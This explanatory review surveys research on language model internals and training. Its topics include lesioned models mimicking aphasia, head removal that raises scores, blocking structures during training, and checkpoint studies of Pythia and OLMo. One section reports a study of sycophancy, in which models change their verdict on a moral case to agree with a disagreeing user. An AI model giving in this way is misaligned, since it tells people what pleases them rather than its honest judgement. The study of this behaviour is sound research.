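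A falling total measures the severity of the impairment but not its type. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell Broca-like from Wernicke-like text. It assigned 80% to 95% of outputs to the intended type, but those outputs came from the copies fine-tuned on patients' speech, not from the lesioned models. The evidence that lesions produced the right type of aphasia consists mainly of examples. For instance, OLMoE with its Broca-linked experts damaged answered only "Yes" to "How are you today?"

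In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged every layer of five language models in turn, rather than choosing lesions for their likeness to a disorder. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and had about a billion weights each. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights to zero in one of the seven weight matrices (tables of weights) that make up a layer. Four belong to the attention heads and three to the feed-forward part. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 responses from 2,528 lesions for 21 symptoms, such as missing function words or invented words. An earlier study had compared this scoring with the judgements of human experts on 561 texts. Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 AphasiaBank texts in the same way, 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers.

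Every symptom appeared somewhere in the damaged models, but the rates were very different. The figures below include the healthy speakers and some responses from intact models.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Straying off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

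Symptoms also combined differently in language models than in people. In the texts that human experts checked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Of 306 texts from people, 50 fitted the pattern of a classic type of aphasia, while none of the 255 from models did.

Damaging the feed-forward part of the models more often made answers vague, formulaic or irrelevant, while damaging attention more often produced errors resembling faulty pronunciation and broken fluency. This difference was small but appeared in all three model families. Damage to early layers mostly affected grammar and meaning, and damage to the last 30% of layers had almost no effect. In a model with 7 billion weights, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

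Some of the gap between people and models may come from the method. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition loops. When Roll and colleagues let them sometimes choose less probable tokens, the pattern of which symptoms occurred together changed. The scores for individual symptoms also varied with the model that did the scoring. Replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results, so the use of zeros is unlikely to explain the gap.

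### Lesions compared with steering

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes searching for lesions that produce a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers used 11 models and two tasks from AphasiaBank, retelling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They trained a classifier on patients' transcripts and added a separate category for "model scrambles", such as stray brackets and endless loops, which people do not produce. For each model and task, they zeroed each attention head individually, ranked the heads by how aphasic the answer became, and disabled more and more of them until the classifier gave the target aphasia a probability above 0.5. Then they restored any heads they could without losing the effect.

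The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, including 15 of 22 for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers they checked from lesioned models. But for the same model and task, the lesions for these two types shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, three times as many as expected by chance. The heads therefore don't divide into separate modules for grammar and meaning.

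The resemblance also did not carry over to new questions. The lesioned models did worse on other language tests, but only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts showed the intended type of aphasia with the Broca and Wernicke lesions. A search through hundreds of heads can find a combination that makes one answer look like Broca's aphasia without finding heads that handle grammar in general.

For comparison, the researchers steered intact models. They ran transcripts from patients and healthy speakers through a model, averaged its internal numbers for each group at one layer, and added the difference between the averages while the model answered a question. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with 1 of 139 answers from lesioned versions of the same models. Steering gives better evidence that the models represent each style of speech in a form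 that applies to many topics. It gives weaker evidence about what an individual head does, since it disables nothing, and a model could imitate a patient's style without losing any ability.

Researchers disagree about aphasia largely because they choose lesions differently and have different standards for a match. Roll and colleagues also found lesions whose effects resembled particular types of aphasia when they looked for them, so their results do not contradict the examples from OLMoE. They reject the stronger claim that damaged models break down as people do, and their symptom counts support that rejection. Random lesions of equal size are also too weak a control for the claim of Wang and colleagues. They do less damage than targeted lesions, which might produce more aphasia-like answers just because they leave the model more impaired. A fairer comparison would use random lesions large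 enough to lower the test score by the same amount, and would score symptoms on prompts not used to choose the lesion.

### When removing heads improves a task

Lesions can also raise a score. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for small groups of heads whose removal makes a model better at a task without further training. They used three models with about 3 billion weights and between 576 and 672 heads each. For arithmetic, they zeroed each head in turn and scored the model on 2,000 problems. They kept the 10 heads whose removal helped most, tried all 175 combinations of up to three of them, and picked the best. They then tested that combination on 1,000 other problems. The separate test matters because the best of 175 combinations would probably look good by chance on the problems used to choose it.

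SmolLM3, tested without its step-by-step reasoning mode, improved from 70.4% to 83.5% on the 1,000 new problems. The table gives the gains in percentage points for all three models, with each model's heads chosen separately for each task.

| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 13.1 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Choosing a sentence ending (HellaSwag) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
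| Programming (MBPP) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

The large gains in arithmetic are hard to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the smallest programming gains, which were only eight and nine problems out of 500. Nguyen and colleagues also say they don't know how much a different set of problems would change the choice of heads.

A head can harm one task because another task needs it, so an improvement after removing a head doesn't show that the head only added noise. Nguyen and colleagues show this with a small attention model that learns two tasks. Both tasks present the same feature, but task A requires the model to ignore it and task B requires a weight of, say, 2. The model must use the same weight for both, so training settles on 1, which leaves a squared error of 1 on each task. If a single head carries this feature and nothing else that either task needs, removing it lowers the error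 on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to 4. Training had already found the weight with the lowest total error, so removing the head harms task B more than it helps task A. Nguyen and colleagues prove that with very small starting weights, training puts the shared feature in a head of its own in four out of nine random starts.

They do not claim that this is what happened in SmolLM3. Their main results measure each lesion's effect only on the task they chose it for, so the heads that hurt arithmetic may be useful elsewhere. Zeroing a head can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. Rushing and Nanda found a head in a small Pythia model that directly supported the correct token, yet zeroing it sometimes raised that token's score because of the rescaling that followed. Replacing the SmolLM3 heads' outputs with their averages would help show whether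 the gain has a similar cause, and testing the same lesion on many other tasks would show what the model loses.

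## Blocking a structure while the network is still learning

Nguyen and colleagues improved SmolLM3's arithmetic by removing a few attention heads after the model had finished training. Their results don't show whether the model would have been better if it had never formed those heads. Similarly, a network that fails when a structure is removed depends on that structure now, but it might have learned the task just as well without ever developing it. To find out, researchers have to stop the structure from forming and see how well the network learns.

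### Leftovers of early training

Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist at Boston University, thinks some structures found in finished networks may be left over from early training. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) criticises methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it developed. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she also says that shutting off a neuron may ruin a model's French, but perhaps only because that neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model.

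In a hypothetical network, an early layer adds 5 to a signal and a later layer subtracts 5. If a researcher disables the early layer, the signal ends up 5 too low and the answers go wrong. The early layer therefore looks essential, even though the network would do just as well with neither layer. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues, 2023) describes this possibility and compares such a structure to the human tailbone.

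### Neurons that respond to one class

Saphra's example in the interview comes from image classifiers, where some neurons respond strongly to pictures of one class, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. A natural hypothesis is that the network uses these neurons to recognise cats.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with lesions. They measured how strongly each neuron favours one class with a selectivity index:

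selectivity = (highest class average − average for all other classes) / (highest class average + average for all other classes)

A neuron with an average activity of 3 for cats and 1 for the other classes scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. One that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. The index can give a useful neuron a low score. A neuron whose activity is 2 for five of ten classes and 0 for the other five divides the classes perfectly into two groups but scores only 0.38.

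Morcos and colleagues disabled neurons in three networks, which classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small photographs of ten kinds of thing (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). The selective neurons were no more important than the others. The rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from losing it was 0.095 for the digits. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so losing a selective neuron tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the selectivity index with a measure that also detects information about several classes. They disabled neurons by setting their output to zero. Unlike in the language models described above, this did less damage than setting it to the average, probably because these neurons often output zero in normal use.

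Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that such lesions cannot show whether a network needs to learn selectivity. Other neurons may act as backups, as some attention heads do, and the rest of the network has learned to work with whichever neuron the experimenter removes. They therefore added selectivity to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

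A negative α penalises selectivity, because the network can then lower its loss by becoming less selective, while a positive α promotes selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different seeds for each value of α.

In ResNet18, an image network trained on 200 classes of small photographs, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.6% to 53.6%. Every value tested between −0.1 and −2.5 raised accuracy, so the gain doesn't depend on one lucky setting. At −3, selectivity was only a third of its normal level and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level.

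Two other networks, both trained on CIFAR-10, gained nothing from the penalty but lost little accuracy, so their selectivity was mostly unnecessary. In one of them, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop of about 2%. The penalty therefore improved only one of the three networks, although Saphra says in the interview that preventing selective neurons improves performance. Promoting selectivity harmed all three. In ResNet18, accuracy fell even at the smallest positive α and was down to about 25% at α = 5.

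The penalty might leave selectivity in combinations of neurons, since several neurons together can respond to cats alone even if no single neuron does. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew. In the last two layers they examined, however, the penalty hardly changed them, so some selectivity remained. When they promoted selectivity instead, many neurons in one network stopped responding to any image. Changing the activation function prevented this, but accuracy still fell sharply.

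### When selectivity matters

It is puzzling that networks develop class-selective neurons if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, looked for an explanation by tracking selectivity in a larger network, ResNet-50, as it trained on ImageNet (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data and fell over the next few passes, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

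Lesioning selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more damage during the first few passes through the training data than later, although this was less clear in one of the three groups of layers. Lesioning random neurons in the same layers did even more damage at every stage of training. In the last group of layers, selective neurons mattered more than random ones throughout training.

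Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers with α at −20, training five networks in each condition. Accuracy fell sharply when the penalty applied from the start, but networks penalised only after the first pass or later did almost as well as normal ones. They suggest that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut at first, when the layers respond to images in similar ways and later layers can reuse class signals from earlier ones. The layers did respond most alike at the start of training, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

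Ranadive and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Leavitt and Morcos. With α at −1, penalizing selectivity from the start made little difference in ResNet-50 too, although the two studies averaged selectivity over different sets of layers, so their values of α are not strictly comparable. The harm from the strong penalty was also reversible, since the network caught up by pass 20 when Ranadive and colleagues lifted the penalty after four passes. Early selectivity therefore seems to speed up learning, but a network can recover from missing it. Part of the harm may come from interfering strongly with a network that has barely begun to learn. Promoting selectivity during the first passes also lowered accuracy, and in both cases the network at first chose a few classes too often.

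### Attention that follows grammar

Chen and colleagues applied the same approach to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides. In a trained BERT model, one attention head may link adjectives to their nouns and another may link verbs to their objects. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", the first head would link "ugly" to "nests" and the second would link "builds" to "nests". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

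To measure the pattern, they chose the head whose strongest attention most often falls on the correct partner for each kind of grammatical link. The score is the share of links that the chosen heads get right. They tested the model's grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

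Earlier evidence on whether BERT needs syntactic attention was mixed. In 2019 Elena Voita and colleagues found that removing attention heads with specialised roles, such as following syntax, did more damage than removing others. But Chen and colleagues compared 25 BERT models that differed only in random seed, and those with more syntactic attention did not do better on BLiMP.

Chen and colleagues then trained three BERT models with different seeds and tracked them. In each one, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP scores began to climb soon afterwards. To date each transition, the researchers looked for the step t where the curve bends most sharply upwards, which is where this quantity is largest:

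[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If the score is 20, 21, 40 and 42 at four successive checkpoints, the transition begins at the second, where the quantity is (40 − 21) − (21 − 20) = 18.

The transitions were just as clear when Chen and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, so the scoring method did not produce them. The researchers acknowledge that the transitions may still depend on the training settings. The order of events suggests that syntactic attention makes the grammatical ability possible, but something else could cause both.

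### Suppressing and promoting the pattern

To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues changed the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of γ over all grammatical links

For two linked words, γ is the largest attention weight any head gives from the first word to the second, plus the largest in the other direction. If these are 0.6 and 0.3 for "ugly" and "nests", γ is 0.9. Each pair adds λ times γ to the loss, so a positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. With λ at 0.001, the value used for temporary suppression, this pair adds 0.0009.

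The table shows averages over three seeds. Guessing on BLiMP would give 50%.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Prediction loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

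Suppressing the pattern throughout training lowered the grammar score and prevented its sudden rise. A general loss of quality is unlikely to explain the lower score. The suppressed models were also worse at predicting words, but models trained to promote syntactic attention were even worse at this and still had normal grammar scores.

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar is stronger than their results justify. The suppressed models still scored well above chance, and the researchers accept that these models handled some of the grammar in other ways. The 7-point gap at 100,000 steps is statistically significant. At 300,000 steps the gap is 13 points, but each average has a standard error of 5 points, so the gap's standard error is about 7.

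Training models to have more syntactic attention than usual did not clearly improve their grammar, and it harmed other abilities. After 100,000 steps and some fine-tuning, these models averaged 59% on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, while the normal models averaged 74%.

The suppressed models had their own sudden drop in loss at about step 6,000, and for a short time they predicted words better than the normal models. They improved first at predictions that draw on a long stretch of text, and only later at those based on a few nearby words. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with another way of predicting words that relies more on distant context. They suggest that simple training data may likewise encourage simple solutions, which help early and do harm later. If so, this would count against Elman's idea of starting small, but they did not test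 this by varying the data.

Competition of this kind would explain why suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps sped up learning. But the benefit was small and had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues also chose 3,000 steps from several durations because it gave the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps, so some of the 0.02 advantage at that point may be luck.

If the penalty continued past the drop at step 6,000, the usual jump in syntactic attention never came, even after the penalty ended. Ending the penalty during that drop produced the worst models. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment with repeated sequences, the same change to the loss could help or harm depending on when it happened.

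### Combining lesions with blocking

Lesioning a structure and blocking it during training test different things, so researchers learn most by doing both. The two results can combine in four ways.

| Lesion after training | Blocking during training | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harm | The network uses the structure and found no equally good way to learn without it. |
| Harm | No harm | The network now depends on the structure, but could have learned in another way. |
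| No harm | Harm | The structure helped the network learn and is now a leftover, or other parts can take over its work. |
| No harm | No harm | The structure is probably a by-product of training. |

Lesioning syntactic attention and blocking it both do harm, although the lesions were in different networks from the ones Chen and colleagues trained. In the invented example of layers that add and subtract 5, a lesion would do harm but blocking would not. In the early and middle layers of image classifiers, lesioning selective neurons does no more harm than lesioning other neurons, and the effect of blocking selectivity depends on the penalty's strength and timing. A mild penalty does little or no harm, which suggests that selectivity is a by-product. A strong penalty from the start does harm, which suggests that selectivity is useful early in training and remains after it is no longer needed.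 Blocking can also improve the network, as it did in ResNet18, which means that the structure was hurting performance.

### Did the penalty block only grammar?

All these conclusions assume the penalty changed only what the experimenters meant it to change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might also affect something closely related to syntactic attention. But they note that it targets a specific pattern, and that whenever they changed when syntactic attention began, grammar scores still rose afterward.

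However, grammatically linked words are often close together, so a penalty on attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed models gave nearby words much less attention than normal models do. This could lower the grammar score, because nearby words help BERT predict a hidden word for many reasons besides grammar. Changing the timing of the penalty cannot show whether the score falls because of lost attention to nearby words or to grammatical partners, because both kinds of attention would probably return together.

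A better control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but have no grammatical link. If grammar scores fell just as far, blocking the grammatical links specifically would not explain the drop. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test, which would serve the same purpose as the random heads in a lesion study or the random sentences that Dai and colleagues removed. Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to which information a model uses, so a model could still get some grammatical information by other routes.

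In 2026, Biderman and colleagues cited the BERT result as evidence that internal syntactic structure leads to the learning of grammatical rules. They added no new test of it, and Saphra is an author of both papers. They also cited a study from the same year by Kangaslahti and colleagues, which found that a smooth overall loss curve can hide sudden gains in particular skills. This finding supports a suggestion by Chen and colleagues about their suppressed models. The loss of those models declined gradually after step 6,000, while their predictions from shorter and shorter stretches of text improved in separate jumps.

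## Following open language models through their checkpoints

Chen and colleagues could tell when syntactic attention began because they trained their own BERT models and saved copies along the way. Few research groups can afford to do that with models that have several billion weights, so most study training runs that others have paid for and published. They often use the Pythia and OLMo model families.

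### What the open families release

Pythia, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is a set of ten models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. All were trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so every model has been trained on about 2.1 billion tokens by step 1,000. EleutherAI also published the text in training order, so researchers can look up exactly what a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint. The order is the same for all sizes, so the data cannot explain a difference between a small and a large model at the same step.

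Research on memorisation depends on this record. The Pythia team predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text from late in training, but found no effect of order in its first experiments. According to Biderman and colleagues, later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Other work they cite found that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, so recency is not the only factor.

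PolyPythias has ten seeds per size but covers only the models with up to 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained these runs, state that the seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, although Trott describes the data order as the same across them. The team shuffled the documents before cutting them into sequences, so even the sequences differ between seeds. A result that holds across PolyPythias therefore does not depend on one particular order of the text.

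The Allen Institute for AI, another non-profit, develops OLMo and has released all the data and intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 3 (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*). OLMo models are trained on trillions of tokens, at least ten times as many as Pythia, and the published checkpoints also cover the later training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

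### From single words to longer sequences

The most regular finding is about what a model's predictions resemble as training proceeds. An n-gram model, a much older kind of language model, estimates the probability of a word only by counting how often it has followed the previous n − 1 words. With n = 1 it uses just the word's overall frequency, with n = 2 it uses pairs of words, and so on.

A model might have to predict the last word of the sentence "Season the soup with salt and pepper". In an invented collection of a million words, "pepper" occurs 40 times and "the" 50,000 times. The word "and" occurs 25,000 times, and is followed by "pepper" 25 times and by "the" 2,500 times. The pair "salt and" occurs 30 times, and is followed by "pepper" 24 times and by "the" once.

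| What the prediction uses | Probability of "pepper" | Probability of "the" | Loss on "pepper" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.00004 | 0.05 | 10.1 |
| The previous word, "and" | 0.001 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| The previous two words, "salt and" | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

Early in training, a language model's predictions resemble the first row. The model gives high probability to "the" almost everywhere, because that lowers the average loss without any knowledge of the context. Its predictions later resemble the second row, and then the third. Trott describes a 2024 study by Tyler Chang and colleagues in which small models' predictions came closest to word frequencies at about step 1,000, and then to the frequencies of two-, three-, four- and five-word sequences, in that order.

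*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested how general this is with 1,418 checkpoints. The models included all sizes of Pythia, two sizes of GPT-2, and 18 new models trained on the same text in the same order. Six of the new models were transformers, six were Mamba models and six were RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV carry a running memory forward, somewhat like Elman's network. The test words came from sentences that appear in none of the training data. Every kind of model went through the same sequence. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of the 18 new models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their designs differed.

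The researchers then used three measures to predict the probability that each model gave to each word: the word's frequency, its five-word n-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to the average meaning of the preceding words. Together, the measures explained up to 98% of the variance in those probabilities.

That figure applies to models early in training. The fit was best, at 86–98%, when the influence of word frequency was at its peak. It then fell sharply, though never below 50%, and fell furthest in the largest models. Those models began to do well on standard tests as the fit fell, so the unexplained part probably includes much of what makes them useful. For example, "grit" is a better guess than "pepper" after "The lorry spread salt and", but a model that counts only the last two words has no basis for preferring it. Late in training, the models still gave common words more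 probability than the five-word counts justified.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that any system that learns by predicting the next word may have to pass through these stages. Their results fit that idea, but the Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. A close match with n-gram counts also doesn't prove that a model computes those counts internally.

### How far different seeds agree

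The early stages of training are so regular that models with different random seeds briefly give similar answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of Pythia models on multiple-choice tests, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. Most seeds had nearly the same overall accuracy, so models with similar accuracy can still give different answers to the same questions.

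Trott tentatively suggests that the models may first converge on simple word statistics, which even small ones can learn, and then diverge as each generalises in its own way. The seeds of larger models later became more alike again, while those of smaller models did so less or not at all, both in his own work on sentence constructions and in a study of predicted probabilities that he describes.

Accuracy fell in four of the five model sizes between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 of training, and it fell most in the smallest. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to earlier findings that small models lack the capacity to represent the full range of possible next words.

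### One dictionary for several checkpoints

None of these results shows what changes inside a model. A model keeps a list of numbers for each token, but a single number rarely has one clear meaning. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network to rewrite the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where one feature might respond to plural nouns and another to question marks. Checkpoints would be hard to compare if each had its own dictionary, because feature 50 in one may not match feature 50 in another.

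A crosscoder solves this problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It reads the lists that all the checkpoints produce for the same token and computes one strength, f, for each feature. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's list from those strengths:

rebuilt list at checkpoint c = constant + sum of (f × the feature's vector at c)

The strengths are the same for every checkpoint, but each feature has a separate vector for each one. Training reduces

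squared rebuilding error + sum of (f × length of the feature's vector)

added up over all the checkpoints. The second term makes every active feature costly, so only a few are active for any token. If a feature's vector has a length of 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 1.8 at a late one, 90% of the total length belongs to the late one, and the feature mostly developed in between.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features begin to form around a particular point in training and more complex ones form later. They distinguish a phase in which the model learns statistics from a later phase in which it learns features. This distinction agrees well with the n-gram results.

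Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied crosscoders to Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. They asked which features help a model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then levelled off. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, and calculated each checkpoint's share of its total effect.

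| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Importance shifted from features for particular word fragments to features for whole grammatical classes. The shift continued long after accuracy had levelled off, so a researcher tracking only accuracy would have thought the model had finished learning the task. In BLOOM, the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped more by the end of training, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

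Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that people named the features by looking at the text that activates them, which involves some judgement. Features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret, so the apparent growth in abstraction may partly reflect what people can recognise. The researchers also estimated the effects in the table from the slopes of the model's output, rather than measuring them by removing each feature.

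### The same lesion at every checkpoint

The study of ambiguous words that Trott described, *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025), did use actual lesions. Rivière and Trott first measured how well a model's internal representations could explain the variation in human ratings of how closely related the meanings of a word such as "lamb" are in two sentences. At the end of training, the smallest Pythia model explained 15% of the variation, the one with 410 million weights 52%, and the best model 60%, compared with 64% for people. The smallest model came close to its final score by step 2,000, after 1.4% of its training.

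The suspect heads in the smallest model were both in its third layer, and one directed 76% of its attention to the informative word on average. But in phrases like "marinated lamb", the informative word always comes directly before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous word would score just as high. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted extra words, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", or put the information in a verb. The heads in the smallest model mostly failed these tests, while several heads in the larger model passed.

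Disabling the chosen heads did the clearest damage in the smallest model, where the heads probably do something simpler than distinguish meanings. The larger model had better candidates for heads that distinguish meanings, but disabling them did less damage because its heads overlap in what they do. The lack of damage at the earliest checkpoints is weak evidence, because scores there were already too low to fall much.

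Biderman and colleagues point out that the heads that perform this function also appear in different layers in models trained with different random seeds. They conclude that a theory should describe the kind of mechanism that develops, since its exact location may be due to chance in a single run.

### Abilities that come and go

Wen and colleagues found that OLMo 3 and Apertus, an open Swiss model, progress from shallow patterns to general knowledge much less steadily than the stages described so far suggest. One of their tests shows the model a series of sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the series answers with the next number, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. The OLMo 3 model with 32 billion weights scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

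They found similar swings on other tests where a tempting pattern conflicts with the right answer. In one, the examples swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on film reviews, and the model has to follow the swapped labels. In another, the model reads roughly 90 ordinary facts about a historical figure and has to identify the figure to answer further questions.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The model had not become worse overall, because its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable at the same checkpoints. The swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. One further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

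The researchers propose that general and shallow solutions compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data determines which one wins. A small experiment supports the claim about data. When they continued training from an intermediate checkpoint on text that had favoured either arithmetic or pattern-copying in the original run, the model settled into the corresponding behaviour. This does not test whether limited space is the reason. It is also doubtful that the whole model switches between modes, because the same checkpoint often generalised on one dataset but not on a similar one. The correlation between two sets of film reviews was only 0.43.

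Other abilities have declined late in training too. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave models stories in which one character moves an object, sometimes without another character knowing. The models had to predict where the second character would look for it. Late in pretraining, the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights suddenly did worse on stories in which that character had seen the move and the sentence to complete used "thinks", as in "Dave thinks the book is in the". The model seems to have learned to treat "thinks" as a sign that the belief is false, which helps when the character missed the move but causes errors when the character saw it.

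### When models learn to give in

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to change its answer to please the user. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) traced it through 741 checkpoints of 30 models. Each test describes something a person did, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers supply the model's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The neutral remark serves as a control, because models often change their verdict without any pressure.

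Most of these models were already sycophantic at the end of pretraining, although many people blame sycophancy on the last stages of training, in which developers reward answers that users prefer. In OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. This effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps after developers added data containing instructions and answers. In Apertus, the effect stayed low until fine-tuning on example answers, when it rose from 10 points to 27. Later training increased the effect in some models and reduced it in others.

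The questions on which a model gives in to pressure showed a different pattern. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for six finished models from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for how each checkpoint answers without pressure. Using the checkpoint from the end of pretraining reduced the remaining error by at most 15%. Using a checkpoint from the model's own later training, after it had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced it by 85–98%. Using a related model, trained differently from the same starting point, reduced it by at most 44%. In the peanut case, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in one model based on Llama 3.1 and from 49% to 60% in another.

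Two models with similar average scores can therefore have different weaknesses, and a developer learns little about one by testing the other. However, when developers skipped fine-tuning on example answers and went straight to reinforcement learning (training by reward), the checkpoint at the end of pretraining predicted much more of the final pattern in most cases. Huang and Cai also caution that the data, the training method and the length of training all changed together, so their checkpoints show when sycophancy changed but not which of the three caused the change.

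### Changing the pronouns late in training

Researchers can isolate a cause by resuming training from a checkpoint on altered data, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with OLMo 2. Biderman and colleagues had already done this in *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models. They repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7%, for four models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, they also tried altering the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

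They tested the models with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype better than the other. After the change, all four models favoured the stereotyped sentences about gender less often. The effect was greatest in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. Scores on a test of general language ability hardly changed.

The pronoun experiment changed only the pronouns, so it is much better evidence about cause than a curve over checkpoints. It shows that a late change in data can reduce a bias the model has already learned, but not that the original pronouns created the bias. Its weak point is the measurement. Van der Wal and colleagues later found that CrowS-Pairs scores vary widely between seeds, and they suspect that the test is unreliable. The experiment also had only one run for each model size and length of change. If the change had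 made no difference, four independent scores would still all fall about once in 16 tries.

### The dispute over studying training

Biderman and colleagues call for a science of training because, they complain, developers usually finish a model, discover a fault and then cover it up. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for "CEO", for example, the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. The pictures became more varied, but the model's bias remained.

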